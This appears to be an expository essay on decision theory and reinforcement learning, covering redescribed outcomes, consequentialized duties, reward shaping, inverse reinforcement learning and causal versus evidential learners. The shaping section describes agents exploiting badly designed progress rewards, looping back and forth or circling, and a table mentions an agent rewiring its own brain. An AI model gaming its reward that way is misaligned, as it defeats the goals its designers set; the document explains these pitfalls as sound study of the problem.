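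Both remedies conflict with the view, which many decision theorists take from David Hume, that any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the agent's other preferences. Broome concluded that followers of Hume must either give up this view or accept that rationality places no limits on the choices people actually face.

The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid this dilemma by asking Maurice about a choice he could never face. Would he prefer *staying home when the alternative is Rome* over going mountaineering? If so, he cares about what he turns down, and his choices are rational. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, they aren't. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She needn't prefer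 staying home when the alternative is Rome over going mountaineering, so she could fail Dreier's test although her choices seem reasonable. Dreier could ask her about other imaginary choices, but the test would then require a great many of them, much as Savage's theory required preferences among impossible acts.

### Is redescribing outcomes too easy?

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, think that principles like Broome's don't address the real problem with redescriptions. They complain that redescriptions often save an axiom only by making it trivial and are disconnected from the rest of decision theory, and that their defenders rarely work them out in full.

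In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, she takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium, she takes the small. This violates the rule that someone who chooses an option from a set should also choose it from any subset that contains it. We can redescribe her options to include what she leaves for others, in the spirit of Sen's comprehensive outcomes. "Medium, leaving small and large" and "medium, leaving small" are then different options. The guest now satisfies the rule, but only because neither redescribed set contains the other and so the rule doesn't apply to her choices.

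The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in which people make two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 0.10 chance of 500 million, a 0.89 chance of 100 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The second is between a 0.11 chance of 100 million and a 0.10 chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first choice and try for the 500 million in the second. If utility depends only on the money, no utilities fit both choices. For example, if nothing is worth 0, 100 million is worth 10 and 500 million is worth 12, the chance of 500 million has the higher expected utility in the second choice (1.2 against 1.1), but the gamble also has the higher expected utility in the first (10.1 against 10).

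Now suppose that ending up with nothing *after turning down a certain fortune* has a utility of −20. The first gamble is then worth 10.1 − 0.2 = 9.9, so taking the certain money is better, and the second choice stays the same. The −20 solves the problem, but we picked it for that purpose. Baccelli and Mongin argue that if we develop the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, we can either keep the axiom that Allais attacked or reproduce his choices, but not both.

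Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can fit the theory and thinks this is "as it should be". For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and the behaviour is a good means to that goal. He also denies that it is an arbitrary repair to include more than money or goods in an outcome. A general rule, such as treating each outcome as a complete world, guarantees that outcomes contain everything the agent cares about.

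Schwarz thinks economists and philosophers use the same words for different projects. Economists want to predict how people will buy and sell, so they need restrictive assumptions about what people value. Philosophers want a general account of how an agent should pursue its goals given its beliefs. Schwarz rejects Broome's restriction because someone may irrationally prefer one outcome to another and pay to get it. Their choice serves their desire, so the desire is at fault. That seems the better diagnosis, but it means we need another theory to criticize desires.

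### Turning duties into utilities

Moral philosophers use redescription to represent duties as values, a method they call *consequentializing*. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne, Dreier, and Douglas Portmore have all developed versions of it. Suppose someone believes it is wrong to kill one person even to prevent five other people from each committing a murder. If every killing has a utility of −1, killing the one person is better, because the total is −1 rather than −5. But if a killing by the agent has a utility of −10 and killings by others stay at −1, refraining is better, because the total is −5 rather than −10.

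With these numbers, the agent should still kill one person to prevent eleven murders. We could make the duty absolute when the killing is certain by capping the total disutility of other people's murders at 9. The theory would still constrain how the agent treats risk. An act with a 0.05 chance of killing someone would count for only −0.5, so the agent should accept that risk to prevent a single murder. An agent who refuses needs different utilities, perhaps including one for imposing the risk itself. It is easy to write a duty as a utility in a single case, but the number we choose also affects what the agent should do in other cases.

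### What an agent's utility is about

A classification from AI alignment research helps to say what different utilities would commit an agent to. It separates an agent from its environment and distinguishes four things the agent might value:

| Utility depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| The environment | An agent that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible |
| Observations | An agent that wants certain experiences and would happily get them from virtual reality |
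| Internal states | An agent that wants to be in a certain state of mind and would rewire its own brain to get there |
| Actions | A robot that only wants to twitch |

Many agents value more than one of these. Our student cares about both an action (studying) and something in the environment (the exam result). A person who wants to help others but refuses to lie also cares about both kinds of thing.

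Behaviour rarely shows which type an agent is. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation of a happy life. The natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she might care only about her observations and intensely dislike observing herself enter the simulation. The second explanation is more complicated, but it fits everything she does.

Behaviour can sometimes rule out a type, though. Suppose the environment consists of a single switch, and an agent that could leave it alone keeps flipping it. If the agent cared only about the switch's position and preferred one position to the other, it would stop once the switch was in that position. So either it is indifferent between the positions or it values something else, such as flipping the switch. Similarly, an agent that chooses different actions from the same options can't be acting only on a fixed ranking of those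 actions, unless it ranks the chosen actions equally.

### Inferring utilities from choices

The switch example works because we limited what the agent might value. Without such limits, we can infer very little from choices, as Schwarz explains in *Objects of revealed preference*. Someone who takes an apple instead of a banana may prefer apples, may want to leave the banana for a friend, may like taking whatever is on the left, or may prefer taking apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. If we describe the options finely enough to capture all these motives, the same option never occurs twice, and we can't use one choice to predict another. Economists avoid the problem by assuming that people value only bundles of goods, which is often false. Schwarz knows of no good solution.

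Knowing an agent's immediate preferences may not be enough to tell whether the agent is inconsistent, either. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* gives the example of someone whose favorite film depends on their mood. Whether this is an inconsistency depends partly on whether the person would like their moods to stop changing, and their choice of films won't reveal that.

We can still test the theory together with a definite account of what an agent values. Suppose our student's past choices suggest that passing has a utility of 10 and studying has a utility of −1, whatever the subject. Studying is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 0.1. If the student knows the chances, but studies for an exam where studying raises them by 0.05 and not for one where it raises them by 0.5, the account is wrong. Perhaps the student enjoys the first subject more. That explanation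 assigns a utility to an act, but we can test it by checking whether the student also reads about the subject when there is no exam. We can't test the general recipe this way, because it builds the utilities from the behaviour they should explain.

So the main difficulty is telling from someone's behavior whether they have violated the theory. The theory constrains combinations of beliefs, utilities and choices, whether the utilities concern acts or exam results. If studying is worth 7 to a student and not studying is worth 3, effort included, the student makes a mistake by not studying. But someone who sees only that the student isn't studying can't tell whether the student has made that mistake or just hates studying.

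## What should an agent store while it learns what its acts do?

Like the student's average over ten past exams, a number that a learning agent stores for an action mixes what the agent values with how its surroundings have responded so far. When the surroundings change, the agent can't tell which part of the number to keep.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook sets out the standard picture in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the momentary state s and takes an action a. The surroundings respond with a new momentary state s′ and a number, the *reward*. The agent usually has to estimate the probability of each new momentary state, P(s′ | s, a), and these estimates are its *transition model*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each momentary state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest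 expected total reward. In many problems, later rewards count for less, so the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by gᵗ, where the *discount factor* g is between 0 and 1.

A reward can depend on the current state alone, R(s), on the state and the action, R(s, a), or on the state, the action and the next state, R(s, a, s′). Graziano, Gomez and colleagues (2011) note in *T-Learning* that the last form is the most general, but that most environments researchers study use R(s).

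A designer using R(s) can still penalize an action, such as slamming a door, by adding the agent's last action to the momentary state. The designer then gives a low reward to "in the hall, having just slammed the door". Savage's agent did much the same when it listed "having lied" among the consequences.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use rewards to specify what they want, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture many and still lose the game. But they also suggest a small negative reward for a robot arm's jerky movements, because a designer may want smooth movement as well as a finished job.

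### Two doors

A room has two doors. The left one leads to food with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.2. Food is worth 10 to the agent, and finding nothing is worth 0.

One kind of agent, a *planner*, stores the utilities of the results and a transition model. It can estimate the model by counting, as the textbook chapter *Model-based methods* describes. If it found food on 90 of 100 trips through the left door, it estimates the chance of food there at 0.9. To choose a door, it calculates an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the left and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the right.

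Another kind of agent stores only the *action values*, 9 and 2, usually written Q(s, a). It can choose by looking them up, without calculating anything. *Learning to Act*, also a textbook chapter, gives the rule by which a *Q-learner* updates them:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + g × (highest Q in s′) − old Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and the step size α controls how much each experience changes the stored value. A trip ends when the agent goes through a door, so in this example the rule just moves Q part of the way towards 10 or 0.

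Now suppose the chances swap. A planner that knows this calculates 2 for the left door and 9 for the right, so it goes right. The Q-learner's stored values are still 9 and 2, so it goes left. With a step size of 0.1, its value for the left door averages 2 + 7 × 0.9ⁿ after n more trips through it. If it tries both doors equally often, it takes about seven trips through each before the right door has the higher value. But if it always takes the door with the higher value, it won't try the right door until the left door's value falls below 2, which takes at least fifteen trips. Q-learners therefore need to explore, for example by sometimes choosing at random.

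This comparison favors the planner, because we gave it the new chances. If it had to learn them by counting, ten more trips through the left door, with food on two of them, would lower its estimate only from 90/100 to 92/110, or about 0.84. It could give recent trips more weight, but with the same step size as the Q-learner it would adjust at the same speed.

The planner's main advantage is that it can use information from other sources, such as watching someone move the food or reading a note about it, and apply it widely. If twenty other rooms lead to these doors, correcting two probabilities corrects every plan that passes through them. The Q-learner, by contrast, may have to correct the values of actions in all twenty rooms through experience. The planner has the same advantage if its values change. If it has just eaten and food is now worth only 3, it replaces one number and calculates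 values of 2.7 and 0.6 from the original chances.

### What people seem to store

There is a compromise between storing a full model and storing only action values. An agent can store how often it expects to visit each momentary state later on, given where it is now. Researchers call this the *successor representation*. *Reward Bases* gives the formula for the value of a momentary state x:

V(x) = the sum, over all momentary states y, of (expected discounted visits to y, starting from x) × (reward in y).

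This agent can use new rewards immediately. But its expected visits summarize many steps, so they become outdated if a transition along the way changes.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people use such summaries. In their first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, then rated which starting picture they preferred. Next, they saw only the second and third pictures. In some games the rewards for the final pictures had swapped, and in others each second picture now led to the other final picture. Either change made the worse starting picture the better one. Participants then rated the starting pictures again.

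A planner would adjust equally well to a change in rewards and a change in transitions, and an agent that stored only values would adjust to neither. People adjusted to both, but more to the change in rewards. They also responded more slowly after a change in transitions, perhaps because they had to work out the new sequence.

A second experiment tested a simpler explanation, that people just find rewards easier to learn about than transitions. The researchers analyzed the choices of 88 people moving through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large new reward changed which choice was best in a later room, and so changed where the first choice would lead. Participants had to learn only about a reward, but any stored prediction of where they would end up was now wrong. The odds that they switched to the better first choice were about half as high as after an ordinary change in rewards,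 and similar to those after a change in transitions. This counts against the simpler explanation. A mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning fitted the results best.

### When an action's reward hides a probability

We can turn a reward that depends on the next state into one that depends only on the present state and the action by averaging:

R(s, a) = the sum, over all s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × R(s, a, s′).

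If going left gives a reward of 10 with food and 0 without, and the probability of food is 0.9, then R(room, left) is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Using this average doesn't change the expected total reward of any policy as long as the probabilities stay the same. But the 9 looks like a utility for going left, when it is the utility of food multiplied by the probability of finding it. After the swap changes that probability, the 9 is wrong, although the rewards of 10 and 0 are still correct.

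Suppose instead that the left door is heavy, and pushing it costs 1 whatever is behind it:

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Left door, food only | 9 | 2 |
| Effort of pushing the left door | −1 | −1 |
| Left door, total | 8 | 1 |
| Right door, total | 2 | 9 |

The −1 stays the same after the swap because it is an intrinsic value of the act. If the agent minds the effort more when it finds nothing, this value also depends on the result, and the agent should store it as part of R(s, a, s′).

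Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty cans shows how easily values and probabilities get mixed. If the robot searches with a low battery, it may run out of power and need rescuing, which has a reward of −3. Suppose it collects an average of two cans, worth 1 each, when the battery lasts, and none when it doesn't. If the battery lasts with probability 0.9, the expected reward for searching is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. With an older battery that lasts only half the time, it is −0.5, although the designer still assigns the same values to cans and rescues. The average of two cans also mixes value with probability, since it depends on how many cans people leave lying around.

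### Values for moves

An agent can also store values for *moves* from one momentary state to another, and learn separately which actions produce those moves. Graziano and colleagues tested this on a simulated balance beam. One of 101 actions always kept the agent on the beam, while each of the others had an even chance of making it fall. Crossing the beam earned a reward of 2, and taking a safe path earned 1. Their agent settled on a policy after about 23,500 steps on average, compared with about 675,000 for a Q-learner. Once it had made a valuable move by luck, it could look for an action that made the move reliably.

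Values for moves can also stay valid after some changes in what actions do. In *Estimating Q(s,s′) with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020) trained agents to cross a grid and then shuffled the labels of the four actions. The agent with values for moves recovered faster than the Q-learner, because it only had to relearn which label went with which move.

Both methods assume that rewards don't depend on the action, so they can't account for the effort of pushing a heavy door. They can also overestimate how good a path is. In a smaller example of Graziano's, a safe path gives a reward of 1.1 and a risky one gives either 2 or nothing. If no action succeeds more than half the time, the risky path is worth at most 1, but the agent still prefers it because it values the path as if it could always reach the better outcome.

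### Learning from an act

A planner may be unsure which transition model is correct. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the doors have swapped. Its expected reward for an action is then

U(a) = the sum, over all models m, of P(m) × [the sum, over all s′, of P(s′ | s, a, m) × R(s, a, s′)].

This has the form of Skyrms's K-expectation, where the models are the factors the agent can't influence. If the doors are equally easy to open, each is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. If there is also a middle door that leads to food with probability 0.6 on either model, it is worth 6, so an agent that can make only one trip should take it.

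An agent that can make two trips should also consider what it will learn from the first:

| | Doors as before | Doors swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle door twice | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Left door, then left again if there was food and right if there wasn't | 17.3 | 9.6 | 13.45 |

The first trip through the left door is worth 0.5 less than a trip through the middle door, but it helps the agent choose its second door. An agent that averaged the two models and treated the result as fixed would ignore that benefit. It would give the left door a 0.55 chance of food on both trips, for a total value of 11, so it would take the middle door twice.

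The extra value of going left comes entirely from what the agent can do with the information, so it isn't intrinsic. To count this value, the agent has to apply the formula to whole plans, including how it will respond to what it finds.

### Rewarding improvement

One could design an agent to value the change each action makes. If U(s) is the utility of a momentary state, the agent's reward for moving from s to s′ would be U(s′) − U(s).

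Without discounting, an agent rewarded only for changes in utility is indifferent to what happens along the way, because the utilities of the intermediate states cancel. Suppose an agent passes through states with utilities of 0, 6, 4 and 10. The changes are +6, −2 and +6, which add up to 10, the utility of the last state minus that of the first. A path through 0, 9, 9 and 10 has the same total, although its middle states are much better. If the agent instead received the utility of each state it reached, the totals would be 20 and 28.

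Discounting changes this. Let D be the discounted sum of the utilities of the states the agent reaches:

D = U(s₁) + gU(s₂) + g²U(s₃) + …

The discounted sum of the changes is D minus the discounted sum of the utilities of the states the agent leaves. It leaves the first state, s₀, and then each state it has reached, one step later. The total is therefore

D − [U(s₀) + gD] = (1 − g)D − U(s₀).

The agent can't change s₀, so it ranks policies exactly as it would if its reward were the utility of each state it reached. For example, suppose g is 0.9 and the agent starts in a state worth 0. If it moves immediately to a state worth 10 and stays there, D is 100 and the changes are worth 10. If it arrives one step later, D is 90 and the changes are worth 9.

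If we instead discount the new state's utility within each reward, so that the reward is gU(s′) − U(s), the total becomes

gD − [U(s₀) + gD] = −U(s₀).

If utilities are bounded, every policy now has the same value. An agent that moves to the state worth 10 on the first step gets 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for that step and −1 for every later step. The discounted sum of those losses is 9, which cancels the initial gain.

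A reward that makes no difference between policies can still be useful. Designers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster, which they call *shaping*, but these rewards can change what the agent should do. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives an example where each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then add up to −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so the agent does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Similarly, a simulated bicycle drove in circles around its starting point because two researchers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away.

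*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the momentary state, called a *potential*, and adds gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. A step back then cancels the gain from a step forward. By the same calculation as above, the extra rewards lower the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Φ(s) works like the fixed baseline that cancelled out when we compared acts. If the task can end, the potential must be zero at the end, or the agent could gain reward by choosing where to finish.

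Ng and colleagues also proved that if we don't know the transition probabilities, no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the best policies. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with suitably different Q-values. This kind of shaping is therefore more like an initial guess about which states are promising than a new desire.

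### Rewards that survive a change of surroundings

Shaping by a potential is harmless under any transition probabilities, but only if the extra reward depends on the next state. If we average it into R(s, a), it can change which act the agent prefers when the transitions change. Suppose a left door leads to a garden and a right door to a cellar, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. With g at 0.9, a potential of 10 for the garden and 0 everywhere else adds 9 for going left and −10 for leaving the garden one step later. After discounting, these cancel. Now suppose the doors swap, but the agent still gets 9 for going left. Going left is worth 9, because the agent never has to leave the garden, and going right is worth −9, so the agent prefers the left door even though it still has no reason to.

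This matters for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes an expert's behaviour and infers the reward the expert is pursuing. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the program may infer one that includes shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends Ng's result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a particular task. It also explains why observing behaviour in several tasks can narrow down the reward.

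Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the shaping by allowing only rewards R(s). They proved that if the true reward depends only on the current state, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect, then an inferred R(s) that explains the expert's behaviour will yield the right policy under any transitions.

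The researchers tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The program inferred a reward from an ant running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained it again with the inferred reward. It learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. A policy that imitated the original ant scored −58.8, and one trained with the true reward scored 315.5. In a maze where a wall had moved, only the method with rewards for states alone consistently reached the goal. Rewards that could also depend on actions encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

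The ant's score shows that some of the expert's goal survived the change, though much was lost. Another method did badly on the ant even with rewards for states alone (−43.4), so restricting the reward isn't enough. The theorem *assumes* that the true reward doesn't depend on actions, so it doesn't show that agents shouldn't value them. If the expert dislikes pushing heavy doors, a reward that ignores actions will miss this dislike unless the momentary state records what the agent has just done. The restriction can also lower scores when the body and surroundings stay the same. On a simulated running task of this kind, the method scored 891.9 with rewards for states alone and 1839.8 when rewards could depend on actions.

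### The model inside a policy

An agent with no explicit transition model may still have learned one implicitly. If we know that food is worth 10, and that finding nothing and the push itself are each worth 0, we can infer from a stored value of 9 for pushing the door that the chance of food was 0.9. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can often recover such probabilities from an agent's choices alone, if the agent can pursue many different goals.

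The method offers the agent a choice between two goals and observes which it pursues. For example, we could ask an agent to make fifty trips through the left door, with the goal of finding food either on more than k trips or on k or fewer. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the chance of food is 0.9, the agent switches goals when k is about 45, so we can estimate that chance by dividing k at the switch by 50.

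The theorem covers agents that achieve any goal with up to n successive steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.9 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when n is 5 and 0.06 when n is 50. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next momentary state. An agent that just wants food on this trip goes left whether the chances of finding it on the left and right are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.5 and 0.4, so we can't infer those chances from its choice.

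Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 momentary states and five actions. The more steps the agent could handle, the more accurate the recovered model was, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from an agent's choices, but these are the agent's beliefs and may be wrong. Richens and colleagues recover the actual probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds, not just that its preferences are consistent. If we assume only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model instead.

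These results show that an agent that stores only action values or a policy still has the information a planner would need, if its policy works for enough long-term goals. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it can correct one probability without relearning everything else. If the doors swap, the model recovered from the policy will be as outdated as the policy. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole momentary state.

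Adapting to new surroundings can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. Richens and colleagues describe an environment with two features, one of which directly affects the other within the same time step. An agent that knows all the transition probabilities can pursue any goal there without knowing which feature affects which. But according to an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what.

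## Does a learning agent find out what its acts cause or what they indicate?

When an agent estimates its transition model by counting, the counts measure what actions *cause* only if nothing else that affected the result also affected the choice of action.

Suppose a program learns from the records of 1,000 hospital patients, half of them severely ill. The doctors treated 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones:

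| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Treatment helped both groups. But if the program stores only treatments and results, it estimates a 0.58 chance of recovery with treatment and 0.70 without, so it withholds treatment from everyone. The treated patients did worse because more of them were severely ill to begin with.

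Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give formulas for both kinds of estimate. Let s be a hidden state, here the severity of the illness, that may influence both the action a and the result e. Then

P(e | a) = the sum, over all s, of P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)

P(e | do(a)) = the sum, over all s, of P(s) × P(e | s, a).

Counting the treated patients who recovered gives the first probability. Since 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The second uses the share of severe cases among *all* patients, which is half, so the chance of recovery is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 with treatment and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 without. Treatment therefore raises the chance of recovery by 0.15, even though the recovery rate was 0.12 lower among treated patients than among untreated ones.

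Following causal decision theory wouldn't help the program, because it can use the second formula only if its model includes severity. Everitt and colleagues show that merging all the hidden states into one leaves the probability of every action and observation unchanged, but makes a causal agent choose as an evidential agent would. The program's model already merges them in this way. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a designer should decide which uncertainties to treat as hidden states.

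Evidential theory doesn't really recommend withholding treatment either. An evidential agent considers what its *own* choice indicates. A doctor's decision to treat indicated severe illness because the doctor had examined the patient. If the program hasn't examined the patient, its decision doesn't indicate this, and an evidential agent that knew how the records were produced would also use 0.70 and 0.55. The program's mistake is to treat its own choices as if the doctors had made them.

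### Choosing at random

The program could instead flip a coin to decide whether to treat each new patient. About half the patients it treated would then be severe cases, so P(s | a) would equal P(s), and counting would give 0.70 and 0.55. A Q-learner that sometimes explores at random gets the same benefit from its random choices.

This works because nothing that affects the patients' health depends on how the coin lands or on the program's habit of flipping it. Other environments may respond to the agent's policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that tests careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the trial will probably favor careful driving. But if the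 company sells many cars that always drive carefully, people will learn that they can cut them off. Trips will take longer, and some of the safety benefit will disappear. The trial missed these effects because it only measured what happens when the car drives carefully on a given day and other drivers don't know that it will.

Their version of Newcomb's problem puts numbers on this. The opaque box contains 10 or nothing, and the transparent box contains 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee how a random choice will turn out. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The expected rewards are

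- one box: 10p;
- both boxes: 10p + 5;
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Whatever p is, an agent that counts its rewards will find that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Yet a policy of always taking both earns 5, while always taking one earns 10.

The counts differ if the predictor can foresee the random choice itself. With our usual payoffs and 90% accuracy, an agent choosing at random would average $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both, so it would learn from counting to take one. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They think theirs is more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's source code could know the probabilities of its choices without knowing the choices.

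### Learners that face a predictor

Bell and colleagues study agents that store action values when rewards depend on the policy. If such an agent keeps exploring, increasingly takes the action with the highest stored value, and eventually settles on a policy, its stored values will approach the true average rewards under that policy. If another action were better under that policy, the agent would discover this and move towards it. So it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all best given that the agent follows it. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes and earning 5.

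The agent may never settle on a policy. In their version of the story about Death, surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, which is worth 5. An *ε-greedy* agent can't settle on this policy because it takes the action with the highest stored value in all but a small share ε of cases, so it never mixes evenly. With ε at 0.01, Death is nearly always in the city the agent currently favors, and the agent averages about 0.2.

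A *softmax* agent can do better because it gives similar probabilities to actions with similar values. A "temperature" controls how random its choices are, and the designer lowers it over time. The researchers tested such agents with dying in Aleppo worth 5, so that the best policy, and again the only ratifiable one, is to go there two thirds of the time. They ran the agent at least 20,000 times for each rate of cooling, and it reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

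But slow cooling isn't always enough. The researchers constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them evenly, but an agent close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They proved that a softmax agent almost surely never settles on any policy in this problem. They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the agent, with a win worth 1 and a loss −10. In five runs, an ε-greedy agent kept switching its favorite move, and the cycles grew longer. The researchers suspect that even the long-run share of each move never settles, but they haven't proved it.

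An agent could avoid these problems by learning values for whole policies. In the small Newcomb problem, it would discover that policies earn 5 + 5p and would always take one box. Bell and colleagues report earlier results showing that such learners usually end up with the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. A practical agent has too many possible policies to try each one, so it would have to predict a policy's value from its description. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes a related approach to small problems of this kind, using an agent that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward among the possibilities it considers.

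### Planning several steps ahead

An agent that plans a series of acts has to decide which of them to count as evidence. Everitt and colleagues compare three answers. Let h be the history of acts and observations so far, and u(e) the utility of the next observation. In all three versions, the value of act a is

V(h, a) = the sum, over all e, of (probability of e) × [u(e) + the value of continuing the plan after e].

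They differ in the probability they use:

- The *causal* version uses P(e | h, do(a)), so the act doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.
- The *action-evidential* version uses P(e | h, a), so the next act counts as evidence.
- The *policy-evidential* version also conditions on the agent following the rest of its plan, so later acts count as evidence too, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

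Causal theory needs only one version, because supposing later acts by intervention provides no evidence about anything earlier.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, at no cost, and the predictor is 99% accurate:

| | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |
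| Don't look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

Choosing to look is no evidence about the prediction, so the action-evidential agent expects an even chance of seeing the million. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account that it would then take one box, which is strong evidence that the million is there. But it couldn't keep to that plan, because once it had seen the million, it would prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent will still want to follow later, so both evidential agents take one box without looking. The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks.

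Before the prediction, an agent might also be able to pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs, because the contract will cause the predictor to expect the agent to take one box. It ends up with $700,000, whereas it would expect $501,000 without signing. The evidential agents already expect $990,000 from taking one box, so they don't sign.

The two evidential versions can also choose differently. In another example, half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them ill, which has a utility of −10. Seeing a doctor prevents the illness but has a utility of −4. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten. Petting it has a utility of 1, but infected agents are more likely to pet it, and neither evidential agent would. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats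 the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and skips.

That last result depends on a detail of the model. Most infected agents in this example never meet a kitten, but the model still gives them a meaningless second choice, which matches the plan only half the time. This makes the plan look like better evidence of health than it is. Without the meaningless choice, the same calculation gives about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too.

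All three versions treat *past* acts as evidence, since those acts are part of h. A causal agent therefore ignores what an act indicates when choosing it, but uses that information afterwards. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that because of this shift, following causal theory guarantees a loss in some series of choices.

### Asking for success

People sometimes confuse evidential theory with a cruder use of conditional probabilities. In the early 2020s, researchers trained programs such as *Decision Transformer* on records of past behavior to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. To get good behavior, a user specified a high reward.

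Suppose the records contain 1,000 cases where someone took 5 for certain and 1,000 where someone gambled on a 0.1 chance of 10. About 100 cases ended with a reward of 10, and all of them were gambles. If we ask the program for 10, it therefore gambles every time and earns 1 on average. An evidential agent would take the 5, because V(take the 5) = 5 and V(gamble) = 0.1 × 10 = 1. The choices differ because the program uses the probability of the gamble given the 10, which is 1, while the evidential agent uses the probability of the 10 given the gamble, which is 0.1.

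Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that more data doesn't fix this. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but has an average reward of −2.5. If the records contain both equally often, a third of the cases with a reward of 1 come from the gamble. A program asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17. They prove that asking for a result works reliably only if knowing that the result occurred gives no extra information about how the surroundings responded to the acts. Most standard tests involve little or no chance, so the problem had not shown up in them.

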